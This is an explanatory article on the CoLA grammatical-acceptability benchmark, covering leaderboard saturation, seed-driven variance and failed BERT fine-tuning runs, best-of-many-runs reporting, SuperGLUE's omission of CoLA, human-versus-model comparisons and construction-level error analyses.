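By the summer of 2019, the leaderboard had lost most of its value for CoLA. The best systems scored higher than the workers, and many of the gaps between those systems came down to a few sentences. By then the GLUE team had prepared SuperGLUE, which has no acceptability task. T5's 71.6 is the highest CoLA test score in the papers that introduced the timeline's systems.

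Companies kept competing for the top of the leaderboard for several years. Microsoft announced that its T-NLRv5 model had reached human parity on MNLI and RTE, the last two tasks where models had fallen short. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) described an entry called Vega v1 that averaged 91.3, only one point above T5, and called it the first to exceed the human scores on SST-2 and WNLI. Both claims can be true if Microsoft counted a near tie as parity. On CoLA, models had already passed the workers' score in 2019.

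CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, describes the benchmark as effectively retired since late 2022. That date is approximate, because the site puts GLUE and SuperGLUE scores on the same chart.

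## Why does the same model get different scores from one training run to the next?

Fine-tuning depends partly on chance, so training the same model twice on CoLA usually gives different scores. With a good training recipe, the scores are a point or two apart. With the recipe that most researchers used in 2018 and 2019, the larger version of BERT sometimes learned nothing and scored 0. Researchers often reported the best of many runs, which hid these failures and made published scores hard to compare.

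### What chance decides

Three parts of fine-tuning are random. The first is the starting weights of the new output layer, which the training program sets to small random numbers because pretraining doesn't supply them. In the larger BERT, this layer has 2,048 weights, about 0.0006% of the total.

The program also shuffles the training sentences. It adjusts the weights after each batch of 16 or 32 sentences, so the order determines which sentences affect the early adjustments. Finally, most training setups use dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step (a tenth in BERT) to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them.

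In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how the output layer's starting weights and the order of training examples affect scores. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on CoLA 625 times, using every combination of 25 seeds for the weights and 25 for the order, and kept everything else the same. The scores had a standard deviation of 10.1 points on GLUE's scale. The best run scored 67.6 on the development set, while earlier papers had reported 62.1 and 60.6 for the same model.

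Neither the starting weights nor the order of the training data was the dominant source of variation. The standard deviation averaged 9.0 among runs that shared the same starting weights and 9.5 among runs that shared the same data order. Some seeds did better than others, and one set of starting weights had the highest average on both CoLA and RTE and came second and third on the other two tasks that Dodge and colleagues tried.

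### Failed runs

When scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, much of that spread comes from failed runs, which end no better than always giving the most common answer. Most runs are therefore not necessarily about 10 points from the average. On CoLA, a failed run typically labels every sentence acceptable, so its MCC is 0.

In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT on CoLA with 25 seeds. They followed the recipe BERT's developers recommended, which makes three passes (epochs) through the training sentences. The mean score was 45.6, the standard deviation 25.6 and the best score 64.6.

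A simple pattern reproduces these figures. Suppose 6 of the 25 runs fail and score 0, and the other 19 each score 60. The mean is 19 × 60 / 25 = 45.6. The failed runs are 45.6 points below the mean and the others 14.4 above it, so the standard deviation is

√((6 × 45.6² + 19 × 14.4²) / 25) = 25.6

So about a quarter of the runs probably failed, and it is likely that few runs scored anywhere near the mean.

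These failures are more visible in MCC than in accuracy. On CoLA, a failed run has an accuracy of about 70%, and a run with an MCC of 0.60 has one of about 84%. Measured by accuracy, Mosbach and colleagues' 25 runs would have had a mean of about 81% and a standard deviation of only 6 points.

A small standard deviation can also result from many runs failing. On RTE, the same recipe had a mean accuracy of 50.9% and a standard deviation of 4.5. The average run did worse than always giving the most common answer, which scores 53%, and the scores were close together mainly because so many runs had failed.

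### Why runs fail

After each batch, the training program works backwards from the output layer, calculating a gradient for every weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the error. Mosbach and colleagues compared a failed run on RTE with a successful one. In the failed run the gradients were almost zero below the top layers, a problem known as vanishing gradients, so the lower layers hardly changed and the training error stayed close to what guessing would give. The successful run also had small gradients at first, but they started to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were almost a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

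Mosbach and colleagues traced the problem to steps that were too large early in training. Most researchers fine-tuned BERT with a version of Adam, a method for deciding how far to move each weight. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of its square, v, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at 0, so they are too low for the first steps. Standard Adam corrects for this, but BERT's developers left out the correction. With the usual settings, step t is then too large by a factor of

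(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

The first update is 3.2 times as large as intended, and the factor peaks at about 6.6 around step 12. To keep early updates small, the recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, which for CoLA in batches of 16 is about 160 of 1,600 steps. When the learning rate peaks at step 160, updates are still 2.6 times as large as intended. Large tasks such as MNLI are affected much less, because most of their training happens after the factor has fallen close to 1.

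Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, reached the same diagnosis at about the same time. They trained with 50 seeds on each of four tasks, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55% accuracy. Restoring it greatly reduced the spread of scores.

| Recipe for the larger BERT on CoLA | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
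|---|---|---|---|
| Three epochs, no correction (Mosbach and colleagues) | 45.6 | 25.6 | 64.6 |
| 20 epochs with the correction (Mosbach and colleagues) | 62.1 | 1.8 | 65.3 |
| Three epochs with the correction (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.0 | 1.5 | not given |
| Longer training with the correction (Zhang and colleagues) | 62.4 | 1.7 | not given |

Zhang and colleagues scored their models on half of the development set, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the others. Still, their results suggest that the correction alone is enough on CoLA. Mosbach and colleagues' mean score rose by 16.5 points but their best score rose by less than one, so anyone who reported only the best run would have missed both the problem and the improvement.

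The correction does not remove all variation. Mosbach and colleagues found that RTE runs with almost the same training error could still differ noticeably on the development set. They attribute the remaining spread to differences in how well each run's model generalises to new examples.

### Two other explanations

Many researchers had blamed small training sets. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by training on only 1,000 CoLA sentences. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs, but only one failed when they trained for as many steps as on the full set. Scores were lower, as one would expect with less data, but the number of steps evidently mattered more for stability than the number of sentences.

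The other suspected cause was that fine-tuning makes a network forget what it learned in pretraining. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) proposed *Mixout*, which randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values at each step. On CoLA, 7 of their 20 runs failed with the usual recipe, but only one did with Mixout. The mean score rose from 38.8 to 57.4, though the best fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.1.

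The remedy worked, but forgetting probably did not cause the failed runs. Mosbach and colleagues found that these runs lost some of their ability to predict hidden words, mostly in the top ten or so of BERT's 24 layers. But the runs had not learned the new task either, so the failure in training probably caused the forgetting. Mixout and several other remedies helped much less once Zhang and colleagues restored the correction to Adam, which suggests that the remedies had mostly been compensating for its absence.

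### Was CoLA a stable task?

Mosbach and colleagues say that earlier work had found fine-tuning on CoLA "particularly stable", which seems at odds with a standard deviation of 25.6. Part of the explanation is that a failed run scores about 60 points lower on CoLA but perhaps 15 lower on RTE, so CoLA can have fewer failures and still have a much larger standard deviation.

Dodge and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their runs often failed on RTE and MRPC. On CoLA, if failed runs score 0 and the rest about 62, a standard deviation of 10.1 means that at most about 3% of the runs failed.

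The other results do not fit. Lee and colleagues, whom Mosbach and colleagues also cite for CoLA's stability, had a failure rate of 35%. Mosbach and colleagues' figures imply a failure rate of about 24%, although they say elsewhere that the result with one failed run was similar to training on the full set. One failure in 25 would give a standard deviation of only about 12.

Lee and colleagues used batches of 32, which halves the number of steps and probably increased their failure rate. But Dodge and Mosbach used nearly identical settings, and the gap between 3% and 24% is too large to be chance. A difference in software could plausibly explain it, but nobody has identified one. Training on CoLA was therefore stable in some laboratories and not in others, even with the same published recipe.

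### Reporting the best of many runs

Once researchers knew that runs could fail, they often trained a model a few times and, as Lee and colleagues note, reported the highest development score. The 62.1 that Dodge and colleagues used for comparison was already such a score. It came from *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018), which reported the best of 20 BERT training runs on each small task.

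Phang and colleagues tested a method that trains BERT on a larger labelled task before the final one. For their GLUE entry, they trained 100 times on each small task and submitted the run with the best development score. The method lowered BERT's development score on CoLA, so for that task they submitted a BERT without the extra training. It scored 62.1 on the test set, while BERT's developers had reported 60.5. The new method cannot explain this gain, although the score is listed under its name. The gain may come from the extra runs or from chance, since 1.6 points is a small difference on 1,063 sentences.

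The effect of repeated attempts is easy to estimate. Assume that scores follow a bell curve with the mean of 62.1 and standard deviation of 1.8 that Mosbach and colleagues got from their improved recipe. The expected best score then depends on the number of runs:

| Number of runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 65.5 |
| 100 | 66.6 |
| 625 | 67.7 |

The last figure is close to the 67.6 that Dodge and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, because they used a different training recipe. Still, it shows that a high score can come from many attempts alone, so a laboratory with more computers can report a higher score for the same model.

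Choosing the best run also inflates its development score, because that run did best partly by luck on those particular sentences. Zhang and colleagues used their 50 runs to simulate choosing the best from different numbers of runs. The expected development score kept rising with the number of runs, but beyond a certain point the score on held-out sentences fell. They recommend choosing from 5 or 10 runs.

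Dodge and colleagues found that a failed run on CoLA could usually be recognised halfway through the first epoch. They suggest starting many runs, stopping the worst after 20–30% of the training, and finishing the rest. This takes less computation than finishing every run, but the result is still the best of many runs. Zhang and colleagues consider so many restarts unnecessary once Adam's bias correction is restored.

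Comparisons between models also depend on how each score was chosen. BERT's 67.6 is the best of 625 runs, while RoBERTa's 68.0 is the median of five. A typical RoBERTa run was therefore slightly better than the best BERT run, and the 0.4-point gap understates RoBERTa's lead. BERT's score is also higher than the 63.6 first published for XLNet, a newer model, but that comparison is much less informative because XLNet might also have gained several points from hundreds of runs.

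### How large must a gap be?

Chance in training is separate from the margin of error that comes from a limited test set. A score from one run is subject to both. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a standard formula for the number of runs needed to tell two systems apart despite chance in training:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and Δ is the true difference between the systems. With n runs of each system, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will detect the difference 90% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.8, each system needs about 17 runs to detect a difference of 2 points on CoLA, and about 68 to detect a difference of 1 point. With the old recipe's standard deviation of 25.6, detecting 2 points would take more than 3,000 runs. The formula is rough when some runs fail, because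 it assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

Few papers from 2019 came close to 17 runs, although the leading ensembles were less than a point apart on CoLA.

Two runs can also get similar scores without giving the same answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Its CoLA scores averaged 64.5 with a standard deviation of 0.64, but two runs gave different answers on an average of about 6% of the development sentences. This is about 60 sentences, far more than separated the leading ensembles.

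The same figures show what an ensemble can gain. Two runs were both right on 82.5% of sentences and both wrong on about 12%. Averaging several runs' predictions can correct some of the mistakes on which they differ, and it makes the result depend less on the random seed. It does little for the mistakes they share, which are about four fifths of each run's errors.

The best of many single runs is a poor comparison for an ensemble, since it benefits from luck that the ensemble mostly cancels out.

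### Do newer models still vary?

The failures that affected BERT on CoLA are largely avoidable now, but scores still vary between runs, and runs still fail in some settings. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa was stable on CoLA, but its standard deviation was 18.2 on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, compared with 0.5 on GLUE's version, which has almost the same number of training examples. One difference was that the learning rate for the unstable version was twice as high, which fits the view that large steps cause failures. No seed was best on every task. Their CoLA average was also 3.5 points below the 68.0 published for RoBERTa, a gap more than five times the spread between their seeds. They attribute it to differences in the training script and missing details of the original settings, so unreported training details can affect a score more than the seed does.

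Similar problems occur with much larger models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia to reason in Greek and spent weeks trying to improve the training data. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or the recipe. The earlier comparisons between single runs were therefore unreliable, though three runs are too few to show how often a low score occurs.

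Smaller classifiers can be erratic too. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), RoBERTa's F1 score on one dataset averaged 0.44 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21. More training data seems to reduce the variation. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), four runs on the full training set reached accuracies between 86.8% and 86.9%, while two runs on a fifth of the data had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, a rough estimate given so few runs.

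Some researchers now repeat their runs with different seeds before relying on their smallest gaps. The Turkish model in *TabiBERT* (2025) led an older one, BERTurk, by 0.18 points on one group of tasks after a single run each. Over five seeds the lead shrank to 0.11, about the same as the spread between seeds, and the paper treats margins below one point as indicative only. A gap can also persist across many seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, using 15 seeds for each. On one model, 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning.

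Fixing the seed does not always make a result repeatable. In *AQLoRA* (2026), scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. The training software had not been set to perform its calculations identically each time, and the resulting tiny differences changed the score. Reporting the seed is therefore no substitute for reporting the mean and spread of several runs.

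## Why did SuperGLUE leave the task out, and had models really surpassed people?

SuperGLUE's designers never published a reason for leaving out CoLA. They dropped seven of GLUE's nine tasks and kept the two on which people were furthest ahead of models, so they probably dropped CoLA because the gap there had become small. By July 2019, when the new suite was due to become final, the best systems had scored slightly higher on CoLA than the online workers. That lead was too small to show that the systems were better, and the linguistics students had scored higher than both.

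### The case for replacing GLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) set out the case in *SuperGLUE*, which first appeared in May and was revised later that year. Several of them had built GLUE, and two of them, Amanpreet Singh and Samuel Bowman, had also built CoLA with Alex Warstadt. In May the best GLUE average was 83.8, 3.3 points below the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had measured for people, though models were already ahead on three tasks. By early July the XLNet ensemble had raised the best average to 88.4, 1.3 points above people, and models were ahead on four tasks.

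The May version names the three tasks as MRPC, QQP and QNLI. Comparing the leading entries with the human scores shows that the fourth was CoLA. Where the table gives two numbers, the task has two measures or, for MNLI, two test sets.

| Task | People | BigBird, May 2019 | RoBERTa ensemble, July 2019 | XLNet ensemble, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 80.8 / 86.3 | 88.2 / 91.1 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
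| QQP | 80.4 / 59.5 | 89.6 / 72.7 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| CoLA | 66.4 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 70.2 |
| STS-B | 92.7 / 92.6 | 89.5 / 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| MNLI | 92.0 / 92.8 | 87.9 / 87.4 | 90.8 / 90.2 | 90.9 / 90.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 89.0 | 92.5 |

In May, people led BigBird on CoLA by one point, their smallest lead on any of the six tasks where they were still ahead. XLNet's early-July entry scored 67.8 on CoLA, which RoBERTa matched a few weeks later, and was ahead of people on the same four tasks. By October, a newer XLNet entry was also ahead on STS-B, by a fraction of a point.

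### What SuperGLUE kept and what it turned down

SuperGLUE kept two GLUE tasks, RTE and the Winograd schemas, which GLUE had included as WNLI. These had the largest gaps between people and models in both May and July. The task in a Winograd schema is to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "Jane gave Joan candy because she was hungry".

Wang and colleagues thought that GLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge was harder than it needed to be. Some sentences from its small training set reappeared in the development set with a different question and the opposite answer, so a system that memorised the training set could score far below chance. SuperGLUE removed this problem and changed the format. It kept RTE unchanged. Scores on RTE had risen from about 56%, close to chance, to 85% in a year, but Wang and colleagues expected the remaining eight-point gap to human performance to be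 hard to close.

For the other tasks, SuperGLUE's developers asked researchers to propose datasets and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that tested understanding of English and were too hard for the systems of the time but solvable by people without specialist knowledge. A task also needed a reliable automatic score, public training data, a simple format and a licence that allowed researchers to share the data. After discarding proposals that failed these conditions, they ran a simple BERT-based system on the rest and estimated how well people did. They rejected tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training, or too easy for BERT.

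An appendix gives the scores for several of the rejected proposals. The next table compares them with CoLA and some of the tasks that SuperGLUE includes, using the preliminary scores from May. BERT refers to the larger version, fine-tuned only on the task itself.

| Task | What the system decides | People | BERT | Gap | In SuperGLUE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Whether two similar sentences mean the same | 84 | 91.9 | −7.9 | No |
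| Quora Insincere Questions | Whether a question is a genuine request for information | 66.7 | 67.2 | −0.5 | No |
| GAP | Which of two people a pronoun refers to, if either | 94.9 | 91.0 | 3.9 | No |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Whether a label such as "nation" fits a phrase | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | No |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 | No |
| Query Well-Formedness | Whether a search query is a well-formed question | 88.4 | 82.3 | 6.1 | No |
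| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 70.4 | 9.6 | Yes |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 70.1 | 23.5 | Yes |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 100 | 69.0 | 31.0 | Yes |
| Winograd schemas | Whether a pronoun refers to a given phrase | 100 | 68.5 | 31.5 | Yes |

Query Well-Formedness is the closest parallel to CoLA, because it also concerns the form of a string of words. People outscored BERT by about six points, but Wang and colleagues wrote that the gap was "smaller than we were willing to tolerate". They never stated a minimum gap, but SuperGLUE left out every task in this table with a gap of 6.1 points or less and included every task with a gap of 9.6 or more.

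CoLA's gap of 5.9 MCC points falls on the losing side, and MCC makes it look larger than it is. Each sentence is worth about a quarter of a point, so the gap is about 24 sentences, or a little over 2% of the test. In accuracy, CoLA's gap was less than half that of Query Well-Formedness.

Using BERT for the comparison with people made no difference for CoLA, because BERT was already close to the workers and the best systems were ahead of them. The choice mattered for other tasks. In July the RoBERTa ensemble was only 5.4 points behind people on RTE, so SuperGLUE might have left RTE out if it had used the best available system instead.

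### Stated reasons and inferred ones

The SuperGLUE paper gives no reason specific to CoLA, only a general rule that tasks must leave a gap between model and human performance. Its appendix on excluded tasks covers only new proposals, not the seven tasks dropped from GLUE. In the November 2019 slides *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman describes the team as having "rebuilt GLUE from scratch", starting from the call for proposals. This suggests that GLUE's tasks got no preference and stayed only if they were clearly hard.

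In their paper on Chinese acceptability, Hu and colleagues say that SuperGLUE excluded CoLA because models had surpassed people on it. They cite XLNet, which scored 67.8 to the workers' 66.4, but object that the models were still far from perfect.

Models surpassing people probably wasn't the original reason, because the May version of SuperGLUE had already dropped CoLA when the best system on the leaderboard was still a point behind the workers. SuperGLUE also dropped SST-2, STS-B and MNLI, on which people were still ahead in July, so models didn't have to surpass people for a task to be removed. Hu and colleagues are right that the comparison with people decided the matter, but SuperGLUE probably dropped CoLA because models had come close to human performance.

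The SuperGLUE team probably didn't leave CoLA out just because it tests form. They compared model and human scores on Query Well-Formedness, which also tests form rather than reasoning, and they would have had no need to do so if they had ruled out such tasks on principle. The selection criteria may still have made CoLA easier to give up. The May version asked for tasks that test whether a system understands English, and the final version asked for understanding and reasoning. CoLA requires no reasoning about a text, while all of SuperGLUE's tasks are about meaning.

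Unstable scores are a less likely reason for dropping CoLA. Hu and colleagues mention that CoLA scores vary a lot between training runs, but some of SuperGLUE's new tasks have far less training data than CoLA's 8,551 sentences. CommitmentBank, which tests how far a speaker is committed to a claim, has 250 training examples, and COPA has 400. SuperGLUE also kept RTE, on which BERT's training runs often failed.

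CoLA was not obviously too hard for people either. Their MCC of 66.4 was the lowest human score among the GLUE tasks scored on a single measure, but it corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 86%, higher than their 80% on WiC. Copyright also seems an unlikely reason, because although CoLA's examples come from published works, GLUE had already been distributing them for a year.

Bowman remained interested in acceptability after leaving it out of SuperGLUE. The November slides describe experiments that use CoLA to train BERT and then test whether it can identify where words such as "any" can occur. CoLA could still be useful for studying what a model had learned, even if it no longer separated the leading systems.

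### Had models surpassed people?

The answer depends first on which people. CoLA has three human scores, and the systems of 2019 passed them at different times.

| System | CoLA test score | Against workers' majority (66.4) | Against average student (69.7) | Against students' majority (71.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet ensemble, July | 67.8 | +1.4 | −1.9 | −3.5 |
| ALICE ensemble, July | 68.6 | +2.2 | −1.1 | −2.7 |
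| XLNet ensemble, October | 70.2 | +3.8 | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| T5, October | 71.6 | +5.2 | +1.9 | +0.3 |

In July, models had passed only the workers. The comparison with the students is also less exact, because they judged sentences from the development set, not the test set. If those sentences were easier or harder for them than the test set would have been, the last two columns would change.

XLNet's lead of 1.4 points over the workers amounts to five or six sentences. The workers' score has a standard error of about 2.7 points as an estimate of how they would have done on the whole test set, and XLNet's lead is only about half of that. If the error follows a bell curve, there is roughly a 30% chance that the same workers would have beaten XLNet if they had judged every sentence, but only about a 3% chance that they would have beaten T5. T5's lead is therefore reasonably good evidence that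 it matched the labels better than those workers did, though another group of workers might have done better.

Random variation in training is another reason to doubt the smaller leads. Even with a good training recipe, the larger BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs, more than XLNet's margin over the workers. An ensemble's score varies less than a single run's, but nobody submitted the same ensemble repeatedly to measure how much less.

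All the systems ahead of the workers in July were ensembles. A single XLNet model trained on only the text that BERT had used scored 65.2, compared with 63.7 for the best of three versions of BERT. A single RoBERTa model scored 68.0, but on the development set, not the hidden test set. T5 was the first single model in the published timeline to score above 66.4 on the hidden test set.

The July results came from ensembles, but comparing them with the workers' 66.4 is reasonable because that is also a group score, based on the workers' majority judgements. The ensemble results do not show that one model judged sentences better than one person. That would require comparing a single model with the workers' individual scores, and Nangia and Bowman reported only the majority's.

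### Why a score near 68 can count as superhuman

The system's score of 67.8 looks low because it is an MCC, but its accuracy was probably about 87%. The workers' accuracy was about the same, since their majority answer differed from the linguist's label on roughly one sentence in seven.

A model that has learned from linguists' labels can gain on exactly those sentences, and an invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose speakers contradict the labels on 13% of the sentences, as the students' majority did, and agree with them on the other 87%. A model gets 95% of those clear sentences right, so it is worse than people there. It also matches half of the disputed labels. Its accuracy is then

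0.95 × 87% + 0.5 × 13% ≈ 89%

The model beats the speakers by two points even though it makes mistakes on sentences that all of them find clear. XLNet's and T5's scores could have come about the same way, but nobody published their answers sentence by sentence beside the workers', so we can't tell whether they did.

In a later version of the same talk, Bowman (2020) raised a similar worry about popular language-understanding datasets, such as those for question answering and for deciding whether one text follows from another. People often disagree on the answers, and some questions have no objective answer. Models are probably better than individuals at predicting the answer that most people would give, so Bowman asked whether subjective questions were making models "look artificially good". CoLA's labels come from linguists rather than a vote, but the same worry applies.

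People outscored BERT by 14 points on the sentences where all five workers agreed, which is the best evidence against the claim that models had generally surpassed people on CoLA. Selecting those sentences favoured people, and BERT was not the strongest system by July, but the gap is still large enough to cast doubt on the claim.

### What the designers claimed

Bowman and the others who measured the human scores had never claimed that models understood English as well as people do. Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative and wanted to find out how much room models still had to improve on GLUE. The May version of SuperGLUE says that models were approaching the human estimate on GLUE but that robust, human-level understanding was unlikely to come soon. The appendix acknowledges that the team's human scores for the rejected tasks depended on how clear the instructions were and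 how hard the workers tried.

This answers the charge that they exaggerated what models could do, but it complicates the argument about headroom. If the human score is too low, models have more room to improve before they match people than the scores suggest. A conservative estimate of human performance can therefore be strong evidence that people are ahead, but it is weak evidence that models have passed them. If the students' majority judgements are used as the human baseline instead of the workers', XLNet was still 3.5 points behind people on CoLA in July. T5 gained 3.8 points within about three months, so models did have some room left to improve.

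Leaving CoLA out looks more defensible for a benchmark than for a scientific test. GLUE's leaderboard was meant to tell systems apart, and in July the four leading ensembles were within 0.8 points of each other on CoLA. A better human score would not have made them easier to separate. That would have required many more test sentences or labels with fewer errors, which GLUE did not have.

### SuperGLUE fills up too

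SuperGLUE started with much more room for models to improve. In the May version, BERT with extra training on related tasks averaged 69.7, about 20 points below the 89.6 estimated for people. Wang and colleagues admitted that this gap was "not massive", given that they had picked the hardest proposals they could find, but they thought it would be hard to close. The final suite had eight tasks and a human average of 89.8.

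Most of the gap between models and people on SuperGLUE closed within months. In October 2019, Raffel and colleagues reported an average of 88.9 for T5, less than a point below the human score. In slides from November, Bowman pointed out that T5 was still 6 points behind people on the Winograd schemas, and about 10 points behind on a separate set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular features of language. He also said that another benchmark in the style of GLUE didn't seem possible soon, and asked whether researchers' ability to build models was improving faster than their ability to build hard tests.

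Bowman proposed, among other things, building large datasets with very few errors, on which people would score above 99%. According to the 2020 slides, such a test would need at least 100,000 examples so that researchers could compare models with nearly perfect scores. CoLA was far from both targets. It had 1,063 test sentences, and even linguistics students disagreed with about one in eight of its labels. Bowman called the plan feasible but slow, expensive and risky.

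In January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa, a Microsoft model, averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE, passing the human average of 89.8. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field, interpreted the rapid arrival of human-level systems on SuperGLUE as a sign that language technology was improving faster than its tests. The human average was no more exact than CoLA's. For several tasks, the SuperGLUE team had measured people on only 100 examples, so four more correct answers on one of those tasks would have raised the average by half a point, enough to erase DeBERTa's lead.

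## Does a human-like overall score mean that a model has learned the grammar?

A model can come close to people's overall score on CoLA without having learned the grammar of English. The score averages over many constructions, so good results on the common ones can hide failures on contrasts that any speaker finds obvious. In 2018 and 2019 researchers found such failures by sorting CoLA's sentences by construction and by building small tests of single contrasts. Later corpora in other languages also revealed failures, though not always on the same constructions.

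### Which constructions were hard

*Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019) labels all 1,043 sentences in CoLA's development set by grammatical construction. One author, a trained linguist, marked each sentence by hand for 59 features, which are grouped into 13 classes. A sentence belongs to about three classes on average.

| Class | Sentences | Example |
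|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87 | Bo ate an apple. |
| Predicates | 256 | Bo is awake. |
| Optional modifiers | 226 | Bo sang with Jo. |
| Kinds of argument | 428 | Bo voted for Jones. |
| Unusual argument patterns | 421 | I baked Bo a cake. |
| Pronouns that refer back | 121 | Bo loves himself. |
| Questions and relative clauses | 222 | Who are you? |
| Embedded clauses | 190 | I think Bo's crazy. |
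| Auxiliary verbs | 340 | I can win. |
| Infinitives | 170 | Bo wants to win. |
| Complex nouns and adjectives | 278 | Bo is fond of Mo. |
| Coordination, ellipsis and similar | 286 | Apparently, it's raining. |
| Determiners | 178 | I don't have any pie. |

The best network from the 2018 CoLA paper, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), was compared with GPT and the larger version of BERT. Each model was trained on CoLA 20 times with different random seeds.

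| Model | Mean MCC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from 2018 | 0.320 | 0.007 | 0.330 |
| GPT | 0.528 | 0.023 | 0.575 |
| BERT | 0.582 | 0.032 | 0.622 |
| Linguistics students | 0.697 | 0.042 | 0.726 |

Five of BERT's 20 runs failed with an MCC of 0, and Warstadt and Bowman left them out. Including them would lower BERT's mean to about 0.44, below GPT's. Leaving them out makes sense here, because a run that accepts every sentence doesn't show which constructions a working BERT can judge.

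All three models scored highest on the simple sentences. On sentences with unusual argument patterns, such as the passive "I was applauded", each model scored close to its overall average. Sentences with a clause or an infinitive were easier than those with an embedded question ("I know who you are") or a relative clause ("Bo saw the guy who left"). Questions were hard in general, and Warstadt and Bowman suggest that the cause is the distance between related words. In "What do you think I ate?", "what" is the object of "ate", five words later, and a model that fails to connect the two cannot tell whether the sentence is complete.

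GPT and BERT had their largest leads over the LSTM on sentences with long-distance links. These included reflexives, as in "Bo tries to love himself", and sentences with a phrase out of its usual place, as in "Bo practiced on the train an important presentation". GPT and BERT are Transformers, which relate words to each other directly, however far apart they are. An LSTM has to carry information from word to word, which probably explains part of the difference. The LSTM did about as well as the other two on optional modifiers, especially on verbs with a particle, as in "Bo looked the word up". But only 33 sentences have the particle label, and Warstadt and Bowman had said they would not discuss features found in fewer than 50.

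Sorting existing sentences into classes shows where models fail but not why, as Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge. The classes overlap, and each contains only the examples linguists happened to publish. In the development set, 99 sentences contain an embedded question, and many of these probably come from one article on sluicing ("Somebody called, but I don't know who"). CoLA uses that article's 148 examples only for development and testing, so models may struggle with embedded questions partly because the source is unfamiliar. A model may also score low on a construction because CoLA's training set has too few examples of it, rather than because pretraining failed to teach it.

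### What an average hides

An overall score can hide complete failure on one construction, because each construction makes up a small part of the test. Only 56 of the 1,043 development sentences are full questions like "Who are you?" Suppose a model labels 85% of the other sentences correctly but has learned nothing about questions and accepts all of them. If 70% of the questions are acceptable, as in the corpus as a whole, the model's accuracy is

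(987 × 0.85 + 56 × 0.70) / 1,043 = 84.2%

The failure costs it less than one percentage point.

Warstadt and colleagues had already tested single contrasts directly in 2018. They wrote simple rules to combine short lists of words into five sets of sentences, which they expected most people to judge perfectly.

| Test | Acceptable | Unacceptable | How they built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Bo read the book. | \*Bo the book read. | 100 combinations of subject, verb and object, each in five orders |
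| Questions | What did John fry? | \*What did John fry the potato? | 260 pairs |
| Verbs of change | The bubble popped. | \*The bubble blew. | 91 combinations of verb and object, each with and without a subject that causes the change |
| Agreement | My friend has to go. | \*My friend have to go. | 13 subjects and 13 verbs, each singular and plural |
| Reflexives | I amused myself. | \*I amused herself. | 4 verbs, 6 subjects and 6 reflexive pronouns |

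The next table compares each model's MCCs on these tests with its in-domain score on CoLA. The first row is a language model that used CoLA's labels only to set its acceptability threshold. The other models are classifiers trained on CoLA, and the last three were also pretrained on real and fake sentences.

| Model | CoLA | Word order | Questions | Verbs of change | Agreement | Reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
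| Language model with a pass mark | 0.253 | 0.801 | 0.601 | 0.270 | 0.599 | 0.152 |
| Classifier without real/fake training | 0.278 | 0.637 | 0.102 | 0.633 | 0.128 | 0.075 |
| Real/fake network, words learned from scratch | 0.261 | 0.381 | 0.184 | 0.463 | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Real/fake network with GloVe | 0.300 | 0.988 | 0.059 | 0.614 | 0.277 | 0.150 |
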